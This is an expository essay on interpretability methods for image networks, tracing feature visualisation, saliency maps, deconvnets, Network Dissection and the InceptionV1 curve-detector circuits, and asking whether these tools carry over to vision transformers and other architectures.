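# Whether interpretability methods built for convolutional image networks work on less brain-like architectures

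## Convolutional networks, the visual cortex and later architectures

Interpretability research studies how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers built most of the early tools for studying image recognition models between 2009 and 2020, and they developed them on convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters over every position of the input. The tools include feature visualisation (synthesising an image that strongly activates a chosen part of the network), attribution maps (heatmaps that score how much each part of an image contributed to a decision) and circuits (subsets of a network's parts that carry out an identifiable computation). Convolutional networks owe some of their layout to studies of the cat's visual cortex from around 1960. The vision transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, and several later designs abandon much of that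 layout. Researchers disagree about whether the tools still work on these newer designs.

### How a convolutional network works

To a computer, a grey image is a grid of brightness values. A neural network turns that grid into an answer through layers of simple arithmetic, and training adjusts the numbers it multiplies by, its weights. In a convolutional layer the weights form small filters. Take an image three pixels high and five wide, dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, and a filter of two by two weights:

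```
image          filter       responses
0 0 0 1 1      -1  1        0 0 2 0
0 0 0 1 1      -1  1        0 0 2 0
0 0 0 1 1
```

Lay the filter over the top left corner, multiply each weight by the pixel beneath it and add the four products. The sum is 0. Then move the filter one pixel to the right and repeat. At the third position its left column covers dark pixels and its right column bright ones, so the sum is 1 + 1 = 2. Over an even area the two columns cancel. The filter therefore detects vertical edges that run from dark to bright. In symbols, the response at row i and column j is

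y(i, j) = Σ w(u, v) · x(i + u, j + v),

where x is the image, w the filter, and the sum runs over the filter's cells (u, v). A working layer usually adds a constant, replaces negative results with zero, and holds dozens or hundreds of filters. The map of responses from one filter is a channel, and each filter in the next layer ordinarily reads all the channels below it. Training finds the weights; nobody draws the edge detectors by hand.

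Using the same filter everywhere, which is called weight sharing, greatly reduces the number of weights. A three by three filter on a colour image has 27 weights, whereas a single output number connected to every pixel of a 224 by 224 colour image needs 150,528. Weight sharing also means that when the edge moves one pixel to the right, the column of 2s does too, a property called translation equivariance.

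Each response above depends on only four pixels, its receptive field. Receptive fields widen with depth. Two stacked layers of three-by-three filters cover five by five pixels, and three layers cover seven by seven. Pooling widens them faster. For example, it can keep only the largest response in each two-by-two block, which reduces the map above to the pair 0, 2. The pair would stay the same if the edge were one pixel further right, but would become 2, 0 if the edge were one pixel further left. Pooling therefore tolerates some small shifts but loses exact position. Repeated pooling also produces a spatial hierarchy, with fine grids in the early layers and coarse ones in the later layers.

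### What came from the cortex, and what did not

Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, recorded from 303 single cells in anaesthetised cats while projecting patterns of light onto a screen. They classed 233 as simple. A simple cell's receptive field had excitatory and inhibitory regions side by side, with straight boundaries between them, much like the filter above. The cell responded best to a slit or edge at one orientation and in one place. The other 70, classed as complex, also responded best to one orientation, but the position of the stimulus affected their responses far less. One complex cell responded to a thin horizontal slit almost anywhere in a field three degrees across.

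To explain this, Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell collects the outputs of many simple cells that share an orientation and sit at staggered positions, so that an edge anywhere in the area excites at least one of them. They called the proposal tentative and warned against reading it literally. Because spots of light revealed little about complex cells, they searched by trial and error for whatever drove each cell hardest, and they noted that such a search can over- or underestimate the complexity of the best stimulus. Feature visualisation automates much the same search, so it can misjudge complexity in the same way.

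Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, turned the proposal into a working computer model. He alternated layers of "S-cells", which detect features, with layers of "C-cells", which respond strongly whenever at least one S-cell in their neighbourhood does. He arranged the S-cells in planes and used weight sharing, so every cell in a plane had the same input connections, shifted in position. He knew that experimenters had already found connections that the strict hierarchy does not allow, running directly from the relay station below the cortex to complex cells.

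The network learned without labels. For each pattern, the training procedure selected strongly responding S-cells, at most one from each plane, strengthened their active inputs, and copied the same changes to every other cell in the plane. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, LeCun (1989) replaced such rules with backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the output error and then slightly adjusts all the weights to reduce it. His network took a 16-by-16-pixel image of a digit and gave ten outputs, one per class. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989) gives the engineering reason for the layout, which is that building constraints from the task into the architecture helps a network generalise. Such a constraint is an inductive bias, an assumption that makes some solutions easier to learn than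 others.

*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) described a commercial system, built on convolutional networks, that read several million cheques a day. LeCun (2010) called this family of networks "Multi-Stage Hubel-Wiesel Architectures", with filter layers in the role of simple cells and pooling layers in that of complex cells. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used a far larger convolutional network, AlexNet, to win the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. Most of the field then adopted convolutional networks.

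Convolutional networks do draw on the visual cortex, but only in part. Backpropagation, the method used to train them, came from calculus. It sends error signals backwards through the same weights that carried the activity forwards, and nobody has shown that the cortex has a matching return path. Exact weight sharing in the cortex is no better supported. A computer stores a filter once and reuses it, while a brain would have to keep many physically separate sets of synapses identical. Fukushima conceded that nobody knew whether real synapses organise themselves this way, and offered only indirect evidence from the orderly regrowth of visual connections in fish and amphibians. The networks also leave out other findings from the cat experiments. Many cells responded best to movement, and 84 per cent took input from both eyes, but an ordinary image classifier takes one still picture as input.

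### A vision transformer, step by step

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, a design for processing text, to images with as few changes as they could. The resulting vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. Their smallest standard model is ViT-Base.

Given a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the network cuts it into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and multiplies the pixel values of each patch by one learned matrix, which gives a vector of 768 numbers per patch. It adds to each vector a position embedding, a learned vector that marks where the patch came from. Without these embeddings, the later layers could not distinguish the image from the same image with its patches shuffled. At the start of training the embeddings hold no information about the two-dimensional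 grid, so the network has to learn which patches are neighbours. The network also puts an extra vector, the class token, at the head of the sequence, which brings the total to 197 vectors.

Twelve identical-looking blocks follow, each with its own weights. The first half of a block is attention. From every vector the network computes a query q, a key k and a value v, and then

A = softmax(q kᵀ / √D), output = A v,

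where D is the length of a query. The product of one patch's query with another's key is a score for how much the first should take from the second, and the softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The patch then receives the average of the values under those weights. ViT-Base runs twelve such operations, or heads, side by side in each block. A convolutional filter has the same weights for every image, while attention weights depend on the picture, and a patch in one corner can draw on the opposite corner in the very first block.

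The second half of the block is the feed-forward layer, which processes each vector separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a non-linear function and compresses the result back to 768. Both halves of the block add their output to the existing vector, so each patch has a running total of every layer's output, called the residual stream. After the last block, a classifier takes only the class token as input.

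In at least one vision transformer, the class token can go unused until the last block and still collect most of the information needed for classification there. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, disconnected the token from the image patches in the first eleven blocks of a ViT-Base and connected it only in the twelfth. The network still classified 78.6 per cent of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 84.2 per cent with the connections intact.

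Without these biases, vision transformers do worse when training data is limited. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained them on ImageNet's 1.3 million images without strong regularisation, they finished a few percentage points behind ResNets, the standard convolutional networks of the time. With pre-training on 14 million to 300 million images, they matched or beat ResNets. The transformers also learned some of the properties their designers had left out. Embeddings of nearby patches became similar, and some heads in the early layers attended only to close neighbours, although others already attended to most of the image. Transformers can also learn a progression from simple to complex features. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, labelled neurons in four pretrained vision transformers and found mostly colours and textures in the early layers and mostly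 objects and natural things in the late ones. An architecture without a built-in bias may therefore still acquire the corresponding property through training, which makes it harder to predict a trained network's properties from its architecture alone.

### Later designs, and what each keeps

Attention compares every patch with every other, so doubling the number of patches quadruples the comparisons. Much of the later work is aimed at reducing this computation, and it often reintroduces locality. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) traces these developments. The Swin Transformer of 2021 confines attention to small windows and shifts them between layers so that information can pass between them. MaxViT combines attention inside local blocks with attention over a sparse grid that spans the whole image. MobileViT combines convolution and transformer layers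 for use on small devices. EfficientViT uses linear attention, which replaces the softmax with a function that lets the network combine keys and values first. Computation then grows only in proportion to the number of patches, but the network never forms the table of patch-to-patch weights that some explanation methods use.

Two other architectures make useful comparisons because they separate features that usually occur together. MLP-Mixer, from 2021, divides the image into patches but uses neither attention nor sliding filters. It alternates between a small network that processes each patch separately and another that mixes information across patches, using learned weights that are the same for every image. ConvNeXt, from 2022, is a ResNet modified step by step with transformer-era design choices, including larger filters and a first layer that cuts the image into patches, but it keeps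 convolution throughout. A tool that works on ConvNeXt and fails on a ViT therefore probably depends on convolution itself rather than on the other design choices.

Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, sort architectures by three assumptions: spatial hierarchy, locality (near pixels matter more to each other than far ones) and shared weights (the same weights are used at every location). They also built a transformer that treats each pixel as its own patch and has no locality. On reduced-resolution ImageNet images, the large version reached 76.9 per cent accuracy, against 75.6 per cent for the same model with patches of two by two pixels. Locality is evidently not needed for accuracy, although doing without it takes more compute. Removing shared weights as well did not yet work. The entries below for the standard convolutional network, the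 ViT and the pixel transformer follow their classification, and the rest apply the same three tests.

| Design | Spatial hierarchy | Locality | Same weights at every location | How distant parts communicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network (AlexNet, ResNet) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Through many stacked layers |
| ConvNeXt | Yes | Yes, with larger filters | Yes | Through many stacked layers |
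| Windowed attention (Swin) | Yes | Yes, within windows | Yes | Through shifted windows and merged patches |
| Hybrid (MobileViT) | Yes | In the convolutional layers | Yes | Through attention in some blocks |
| Linear attention (EfficientViT) | Yes | In its convolutional parts | Yes | Through linear attention |
| Vision transformer | No | Weak, from cutting patches | Yes, but reduced | Through attention from the first block |
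| Pixel transformer | No | No | Yes | Through attention from the first block |
| MLP-Mixer | No | Weak, from cutting patches | Within patches only | Through fixed mixing weights |

The label "less brain-like" fits the ViT only loosely. The ViT drops the hierarchy and most of the locality of convolutional networks, the two assumptions best supported by physiology, but it keeps shared weights and backpropagation, which have the least biological support.

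### Four things "the method transfers" can mean

The claim that an interpretability method also works on a new architecture can mean any of four things, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

In the weakest sense, a method works on an architecture if it runs there. Some methods fail even this test. Nishankar and colleagues list two that can't run on a convolutional network because they read attention weights, which it lacks. The same two apply to only one of the seven transformer variants in their benchmark, the plain ViT, because the others lack a global attention table with a class token. Often a method runs after some adjustment. Grad-CAM, a heatmap technique that expects channels laid out on a grid, runs on a ViT once the user sets aside the class token and arranges the patch vectors back into rows and columns. How much a method can be adjusted before it counts as a new one is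 partly a matter of taste.

An interpretability method can run without producing output that a person can interpret. Ghiasi and colleagues applied feature visualisation to the keys, queries and values of a ViT and got high-frequency patterns that looked much the same in early and late layers. Applying it to the expanded vectors inside the feed-forward layer instead produced recognisable textures and objects. Whether the output looks meaningful can therefore depend as much on the unit (the number or map of numbers the researcher chooses to study) as on the architecture.

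An explanation can look meaningful without reflecting how the model works. For example, a heatmap may highlight a dog even if the network's answer depended on the grass. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Researchers measure it by covering or altering the parts that the explanation marks as important and checking whether the model's answer changes as predicted. These tests are imperfect, because a picture with a grey square over it is unlike anything in the network's training data.

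Finally, a method may help a person do something, such as predict the model's mistakes or notice that it relies on a spurious cue. Only experiments that compare people working with and without the explanation can establish this. Even a faithful explanation can be too long or intricate to use, and users can gain confidence from an unfaithful one without making better judgements.

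## The visual tools built for convolutional networks

### Activation maximisation

Feature visualisation began on networks without any convolution. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, wanted to see what a unit deep inside a network responds to. They trained two kinds of fully connected network on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and on patches of natural images of 12 by 12. One approach was to go through the data and pick out the images that excite a unit most. That leaves open how many images to keep, and which part of each one excited the unit. They searched the space of all possible images instead, for

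x* = argmax h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

where h(x) is the unit's activation, ‖x‖ is the norm of the image (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) and ρ is a fixed number. They named the technique activation maximisation.

Without a limit on the norm, a linear unit has no best input, because its response to any image that excites it keeps growing as the contrast increases. With the limit, the best input can be found exactly for a first-layer unit, which computes h(x) = w · x + b, where w is its filter and b a constant. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w · x is at most ‖w‖ ‖x‖, and it reaches that value only when x points in the same direction as w. The best image is therefore x* = ρ w / ‖w‖, which is the filter rescaled to norm ρ.

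The edge filter from the previous section, with weights −1, 1, −1, 1, has a norm of 2. Among inputs of norm 2 (with negative values standing for darker than average), a uniform patch of four 1s scores 0, a single pixel of brightness 2 under a positive weight scores 2, and a copy of the filter scores 4, the highest possible score. Researchers can therefore interpret first layers easily by printing the weights as small pictures, which show the edges and patches of colour that the filters respond to most strongly.

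Deeper layers have no such formula, because their weights apply to the outputs of other units, which have passed through non-linear functions. Erhan and colleagues used gradient ascent for these layers. They started from random pixels, calculated how a small change in each pixel would alter the unit's activation, adjusted the pixels to raise it, and rescaled the image to the average norm of the dataset. They repeated this until the activation stopped growing. The procedure can get stuck on a local peak, so they ran it from nine random starts for each unit. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, even for units in the third layer. They also tested each unit's pattern on the other units and found that it mostly excited only the unit it came from.

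Some third-layer patterns looked like rough digits, and others, in the networks trained on natural images, looked like corners. On patches of 20 by 20 pixels the method failed, and different starting points no longer led to the same image. Erhan and colleagues guessed that convolutional networks would make it work on large pictures. The technique needs only a gradient, so it runs on any network that backpropagation can train. The later difficulties lay in producing an image that a person could recognise.

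### The deconvolutional network and the repair of AlexNet

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) started from real photographs instead. For each channel, they took the nine strongest activations in a set of images and traced each back to the pixels that caused it. Their tool, the deconvolutional network (deconvnet), sets every other activation in the layer to zero and then runs the layers in reverse.

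Pooling is the hardest step to reverse because it discards positions. If a two-by-two block holds 0, 2, 0 and 1, max pooling passes on only the 2. During the forward pass, the deconvnet records where each maximum was. Zeiler and Fergus call this record a switch. On the way back, the deconvnet returns the 2 to its original place and fills the rest of the block with zeros. It then replaces negative values with zero and applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, which spreads each value over the positions the filter had covered. Repeating these steps down to the input produces a picture that resembles a fragment of the original photograph, in which the parts that contributed most stand out. For one fifth-layer channel, the nine photographs seemed to have nothing in common, but the projections showed that the channel was responding to grass in the background.

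Zeiler and Fergus then used the tool to find faults in AlexNet. Its first-layer filters measured 11 by 11 pixels and moved across the image four pixels at a time, a distance called the stride. Most of these filters had learned either very fine or very coarse patterns. The second-layer projections contained aliasing, the false patterns that appear when samples are too far apart to capture fine detail. Zeiler and Fergus cut the filters to 7 by 7 pixels and the stride to two. The first-layer features then became more distinct, fewer of them were dead, and the aliasing in the second layer disappeared.

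The new model was also more accurate than Zeiler and Fergus's copy of AlexNet. Its top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is missing from the network's five best guesses, was 16.5 per cent, down from 18.1, and the share of wrong first guesses fell from 40.5 to 38.4 per cent. They report a top-5 gain of 1.7 points, measured against AlexNet's published 18.2 per cent. They call this a test result, although their table lists the figures under validation.

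Part of the improvement may come from a change other than the repair. AlexNet's designers had split it across two graphics cards, which left some connections out of layers three to five, and the new model restored them. No one measured how quickly an engineer without the pictures would have found the same settings by trial and error. The case is still unusual among early interpretability results, because looking inside the network led to a specific change and the changed network made fewer mistakes.

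Zeiler and Fergus also tested their projections by sliding a grey square over a photograph and recording the channel's activity and the network's classification at each position. Covering the region shown in a projection sharply reduced the channel's activity, as expected if the projection is correct. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face changed the classification to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest fifth-layer channel responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classification depended most on a wheel. Knowing what activates a strongly active channel is therefore not enough to explain the network's classification.

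### Saliency maps from the gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, dealt with decisions directly. If a classifier were linear, with a score S(I) = w · I + b for an image I, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel mattered. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a given image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀.

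The derivative w comes from a single backward pass. If a pixel's derivative is 0.5, brightening it by 0.1 raises the score by about 0.05. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel, kept the largest of the three colour values, and displayed the result as a heatmap called a saliency map. The map measures sensitivity to small changes, which can differ from the effect of removing an object. Later attribution methods such as Grad-CAM use gradients at an inner layer instead of at the pixels.

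"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" tested its saliency maps by using them to locate objects, with a network trained only on image labels. The brightest 5 per cent of each map was taken as object and the dimmest 30 per cent as background. Because a saliency map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, a standard segmentation program then extended the object region by colour. The method had a top-5 error of 46.4 per cent in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner, which had trained on object positions. The maps clearly carried information about location, but a map that locates an object well doesn't necessarily show what the network relied on to classify it.

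The same paper showed that the deconvnet calculation differs from the gradient only at the step that replaces negative values with zero. Suppose three units receive inputs of 3, −1 and 2 on the forward pass, and signals of −2, 5 and 4 come back to them. The gradient blocks a signal where the forward input was negative, which leaves −2, 0 and 4. The deconvnet blocks a signal that is itself negative, which leaves 0, 5 and 4, so the 5 passes through the second unit even though that unit output zero for this image.

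The deconvnet does not work well on every convolutional network. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) describes one without max pooling, for which the method failed to produce sharp, recognisable structure in the higher layers. Without pooling, there are no switches to tie the reconstruction to a particular photograph. The paper's replacement, guided backpropagation, applies both blocking rules and would leave 0, 0 and 4 in the example above.

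### Inversion, live displays and DeepDream

Optimising an image can also show what a whole layer preserves. Feature inversion takes a photograph x₀, records the layer's complete output Φ(x₀), and searches for another image with nearly the same output by minimising

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² + R(x),

where R(x) is a penalty on unnatural images. Whatever the reconstruction gets wrong is information that the layer has discarded or that the penalty has suppressed. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) credits Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi with bringing total variation into this work in 2015. Total variation is a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels.

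*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced the DeepVis toolbox, an open-source program with two views of a trained convolutional network. One shows the activations of every layer live as the user moves in front of a webcam. The other synthesises images, using several new penalties to make them easier to recognise than earlier attempts. With the live view, a user could guess what a channel responds to and test the guess within seconds, for example by holding up a different object.

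DeepDream, which Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka presented at Google in 2015, applied optimisation to a whole layer. It starts from an ordinary photograph and changes it to increase the sum of the layer's squared activations, Σ a². The gradient of this sum is Σ 2a · ∂a/∂x, so a unit with activation 3 affects the image three times as strongly as one with activation 1, other things being equal. Repeated steps therefore strengthen faint features and turn clouds into animals. The images became popular as art, but they are hard to use as evidence about a network because every unit in the layer contributes at once.

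Other researchers tried to make synthetic images realistic by using models that learn what real images look like. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, from 2016, searches only among images that a second network, a generator, can produce. The results looked almost real, and the same generator worked "somewhat well" on other network architectures. However, when a generator trained on photographs adds a plausible snout, a viewer can't easily tell whether the snout helps activate the unit under study.

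### Network Dissection

All of these methods leave the interpretation to a person looking at pictures. *Network Dissection* (2017), by David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues, replaced that judgement with a score. The researchers assembled images in which people had marked, pixel by pixel, which areas showed a given colour, material, object part, object or scene. For each channel they kept only the positions with the highest 0.5 per cent of its activations across the dataset, enlarged the resulting map to the size of the image, and compared it with the marked areas by

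IoU = (area in both) / (area in either).

If a channel's active area covers 100 pixels, the labelled lamps cover 120, and 60 pixels belong to both, the intersection over union (IoU) is 60 / 160 = 0.375. A channel counted as a detector for a concept if its IoU over the whole dataset exceeded 0.04. The threshold is low, and the method can find only concepts that someone has labelled. However, networks can be compared by the number of detectors the same procedure finds in each.

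The score also made it possible to test whether single channels are the right things to study. A layer with 256 channels can be treated as a space with 256 axes, and any weighted mixture of channels is a direction in that space. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had found in 2013 that random directions looked as meaningful as single channels. Bau and colleagues found that single channels matched concepts more often than random directions did. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert reported that, in their experience, random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than single channels.

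### The 2017 recipe

By 2017 researchers had many tricks for activation maximisation, and *Feature Visualization* combined several into a procedure with four parts. The paper applied this procedure to GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, a convolutional network that Google researchers had trained on ImageNet. The first part is the objective, the quantity the image should maximise.

| Target | Quantity maximised | Use |
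|---|---|---|
| One neuron | Activation of one channel at one position | Studying a single response |
| Channel | Activation of one channel over all positions | Studying a feature wherever it occurs |
| Layer (DeepDream) | Sum of squares of all activations in the layer | Seeing what a layer amplifies |
| Class | The class score before the softmax | Seeing what counts as evidence for a class |

Optimising the class score instead of the softmax probability avoids a problem that Simonyan and colleagues had already noticed. Softmax outputs add up to 1, so an optimiser can raise the probability of "dog" by lowering every other score, without drawing anything that resembles a dog. Most of the article's images use the channel objective.

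Optimising any of these objectives without further constraints produces an image full of fine noise that strongly excites the unit but means nothing to a viewer. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not fully explain the noise, but they traced an important part of it to strides and pooling. When a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, every second pixel falls under two filter positions and the rest under only one, so the gradient is uneven whatever the image contains. In two dimensions this unevenness forms a checkerboard, and each further strided or pooling layer adds another. Blurring the image after each optimisation step reduces the noise but also removes real edges.

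The article's main remedy is to describe the image by waves instead of pixels. A Fourier transform writes any picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations to fine stripes. In photographs the broad waves are much stronger, with a strength that falls roughly in proportion to 1/f, where f is the frequency. The recipe therefore writes the image as

x = F⁻¹(s · z), with s roughly proportional to 1/f,

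and optimises z instead of the pixels. Here F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform. The scale s affects the calculation twice, once when the gradient passes from x to z and again when the step in z changes x. Under plain gradient ascent, a wave of ten times the frequency thus moves only a hundredth as far for the same gradient. A similar change of variables removes the correlation between red, green and blue.

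The wave description still allows fine detail and leaves the best possible image the same, but the optimiser reaches broad shapes sooner. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not tell whether the change only speeds up the search or also leads it to different images. They noted that the images were still improving after very long runs, which suggests slow progress towards a distant optimum. But they also noted that the wave description reduced noise even with every other constraint switched off.

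Before each step, the procedure randomly shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5 per cent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. Noise that works only at one exact alignment loses its effect after these changes, while a drawn eye or wheel keeps most of its effect. The published images took 2,560 steps each.

Optimisation gives one extreme example of what activates a unit, but the unit may respond to several kinds of thing. The procedure therefore creates several images at once and uses a diversity term to penalise them for being alike. For each image it computes a table G, where G(i, j) is the product of the activations of channels i and j, summed over all positions. The table records which textures and shapes occur together, but not where they are. The procedure maximises the diversity term, which is the negative of the cosine similarity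 between every pair of tables.

For one unit, the ordinary image showed eyes and downward curves, as if the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. The diverse set included images without eyes and with upward curves, suggesting that the unit responded more broadly to fur texture. Photographs supported this broader reading, including one of a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur. Another unit turned out to respond to many kinds of ball. The penalty can also force differences unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes, so the results still need checking against real photographs.

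*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) announced Lucid, the library that made the code public, and notebooks that reproduce the images in a browser.

### Checking the curve detectors of InceptionV1

The Circuits project used these tools to study one network, InceptionV1, in far more detail. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed treating the network as a biologist treats an organism, and studying its individual neurons and weights. They also suggested that similar features and circuits form in other models. Their main example was a family of units in an early layer, mixed3b, that seemed to respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation.

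*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines ten of these units, number 379 in the most detail. Each kind of test it uses has a weakness that another can cover. Feature visualisation always produced curves, even with the diversity term. Since the optimiser adds only what raises the activation, this shows that curves cause the unit to fire. However, feature visualisation covers only extreme activations, and a unit could respond to something else at moderate levels.

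The researchers sampled photographs across the whole range of activation. The unit fired on 11 per cent of the samples. The strongest responses came from clear curves at the expected angle, weaker ones from flat or slightly turned curves, and values near zero mostly from straight lines or images with no arcs. Curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred angle inhibited the unit most. Many of the strongest photographs showed clocks, so the unit might have been detecting clocks. To check, the researchers multiplied each activation in the layer below by its weight. The unit's input is the sum of these products plus a constant, so the products show exactly what each earlier unit contributed. The contributions came from the curves in the pictures.

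Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and curves facing another way. The groups separated well by activation, but the unit's responses matched curves less closely than the pictures suggest. Most of the images he labelled as curves had produced a weak response or none, because strong responses are so rare. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the unit's total output. The researchers attributed much of the rest to faint curves that Cammarata had missed, which they detected from the contributions of the layer below. They may be right, but this isn't separate confirmation, because they used the unit's own inputs to overrule the only independent judge.

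Two further tests came from visual neuroscience. Cammarata and colleagues rotated photographs that excited one unit and found that the unit for the next orientation began to fire as the first stopped. They also drew artificial curves, much as Hubel and Wiesel had projected slits of light. Simple drawings raised the unit's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average, and changes of colour or brightness had little effect. Sharp angles excited the unit weakly, but its response grew as the researchers rounded them. The drawings also revealed a defect, since barely visible changes in angle or curvature could shift the response by several standard deviations.

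Together, the tests strongly support the claim that these units detect curves. Cammarata and colleagues had expected to spend a week on this family of units, but it took them months.

### Reading a circuit from the weights

The remaining evidence concerns how the network builds its curve detectors. The layers before mixed3b contain simpler curve detectors, and a five-by-five grid of weights connects each of these channels to each full detector. In simplified form, with signs in place of numbers, the grids for a detector of upward arches look like this:

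```
from early detectors        from early detectors
of the same orientation     of the opposite orientation
0  +  +  +  0               0  -  -  -  0
+  +  0  +  +               -  -  0  -  -
+  0  0  0  +               -  0  0  0  -
0  0  0  0  0               0  0  0  0  0
0  0  0  0  0               0  0  0  0  0
```

The positive weights form an arch. A short piece of curve raises the unit's activation if it lies on the arch and points the right way, and lowers it if it points the opposite way. Olah and colleagues found this layout for every pair of early and full detectors with similar orientations, and the layout rotates with the orientation of the detector. Reading the weights this way depends on convolution. Because of weight sharing, one small grid describes the connection between two channels everywhere in the image, and because the weights are fixed after training, the same grid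 applies to every image.

The diagrams simplify the network in two ways. The researchers multiplied the weights together, ignoring a non-linear step in the narrow intermediate layer that the real connection passes through, and they left out many small weights whose purpose they did not know. Rebuilding the mechanism by hand is a good test of whether these omissions matter, and Cammarata, Goh and colleagues did this in *Curve Circuits* (2021). They set the weights of a new network according to their account, without training, and its curve units responded to artificial curves much as the originals did over a range of radii and orientations. Their account is therefore sufficient to produce the behaviour, though the omitted weights may still affect what InceptionV1 does.

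Olah and colleagues also traced larger circuits. One spans four layers and recognises dogs' heads. It has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, which inhibit each other, and later units combine the two pathways to respond to heads facing either way. Another circuit detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several units that mainly respond to dogs, and no unit is a pure car detector.

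Some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues suggested that mixing features lets a network store more of them than it has units, with little loss as long as features that share units, such as cars and dogs, rarely appear together. They called this arrangement superposition. Polysemantic units make weights much harder to interpret, because a single weight between two units with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relations.

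This obstacle limited the original project. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) re-examined the same early layers with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The ten curve units did not cover every orientation, and some of the learned directions were additional curve detectors that filled some of the gaps. No single unit had shown these features, so examining units one by one had missed part of a simple family, even in the most closely studied convolutional network.

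## Three views on whether the tools carry over

The curve detectors are the most thoroughly checked finding from the early visual tools, but researchers did nearly all of that checking on one convolutional network. Opinions on how well the tools would work on other networks fall roughly into three groups. Some researchers expect the tools to carry over because different networks learn much the same things. Others think the tools were fitted to convolutional networks. A third group doubts that the tools worked as well on any network as their pictures suggested. These views overlap, and Chris Olah, who led the OpenAI team behind the Circuits project, has offered evidence or arguments for all three.

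### The tools carry over

The best-known argument for transfer is the universality claim in "Zoom In" that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Olah and colleagues called it speculative and stated it strongly on purpose. They compared it with Theodor Schwann's three 1839 claims about cells, two of which survive in modern biology while the third was badly wrong.

Their reasoning starts from the widely accepted view that networks trained on natural images learn Gabor filters in their first layer, which are small striped patches that respond to edges and lines at one orientation. If later layers also contain meaningful features, there is no obvious reason for different networks to agree only in the first layer. And if different networks form the same features in several successive layers, it would be natural for them to connect those features in the same way.

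Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet. In the same four networks they found a less obvious feature, the high-low frequency detector, which responds to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other and so helps to locate an object in front of a blurred background. All four networks are convolutional, and they described their evidence as anecdotal. They said that better evidence would require researchers to characterise the features in each network separately and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them. A correlation between two units doesn't prove that they detect the same thing, because a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies, for example, respond to many of the same photographs.

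A year later Olah put the claim more boldly in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He compared networks to animals, whose anatomies are much alike, and said that the same features and circuits form even when the architectures differ. He described an exception in CLIP, a model trained to pair images with captions. Its early layers resemble those of other vision models, but its late layers contain neurons unlike any his team had seen. One responds to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow" and "lemon". Any comparison of architectures therefore has to keep the training task the same.

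*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) covers 64 networks trained on the same ImageNet task, including 21 transformers and 6 MLP-Mixers, and reports that universality is not tied to one class of architecture. The question is less settled for language models, and *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) still calls universality a conjecture.

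If the claim is right, work on one network isn't wasted when the next one replaces it. Olah (2023) wrote in "Interpretability Dreams" that every feature researchers discover gives them a foothold in future models. "Zoom In" raised the possibility of a "periodic table of visual features" whose entries researchers could look for in any network. If the claim is mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

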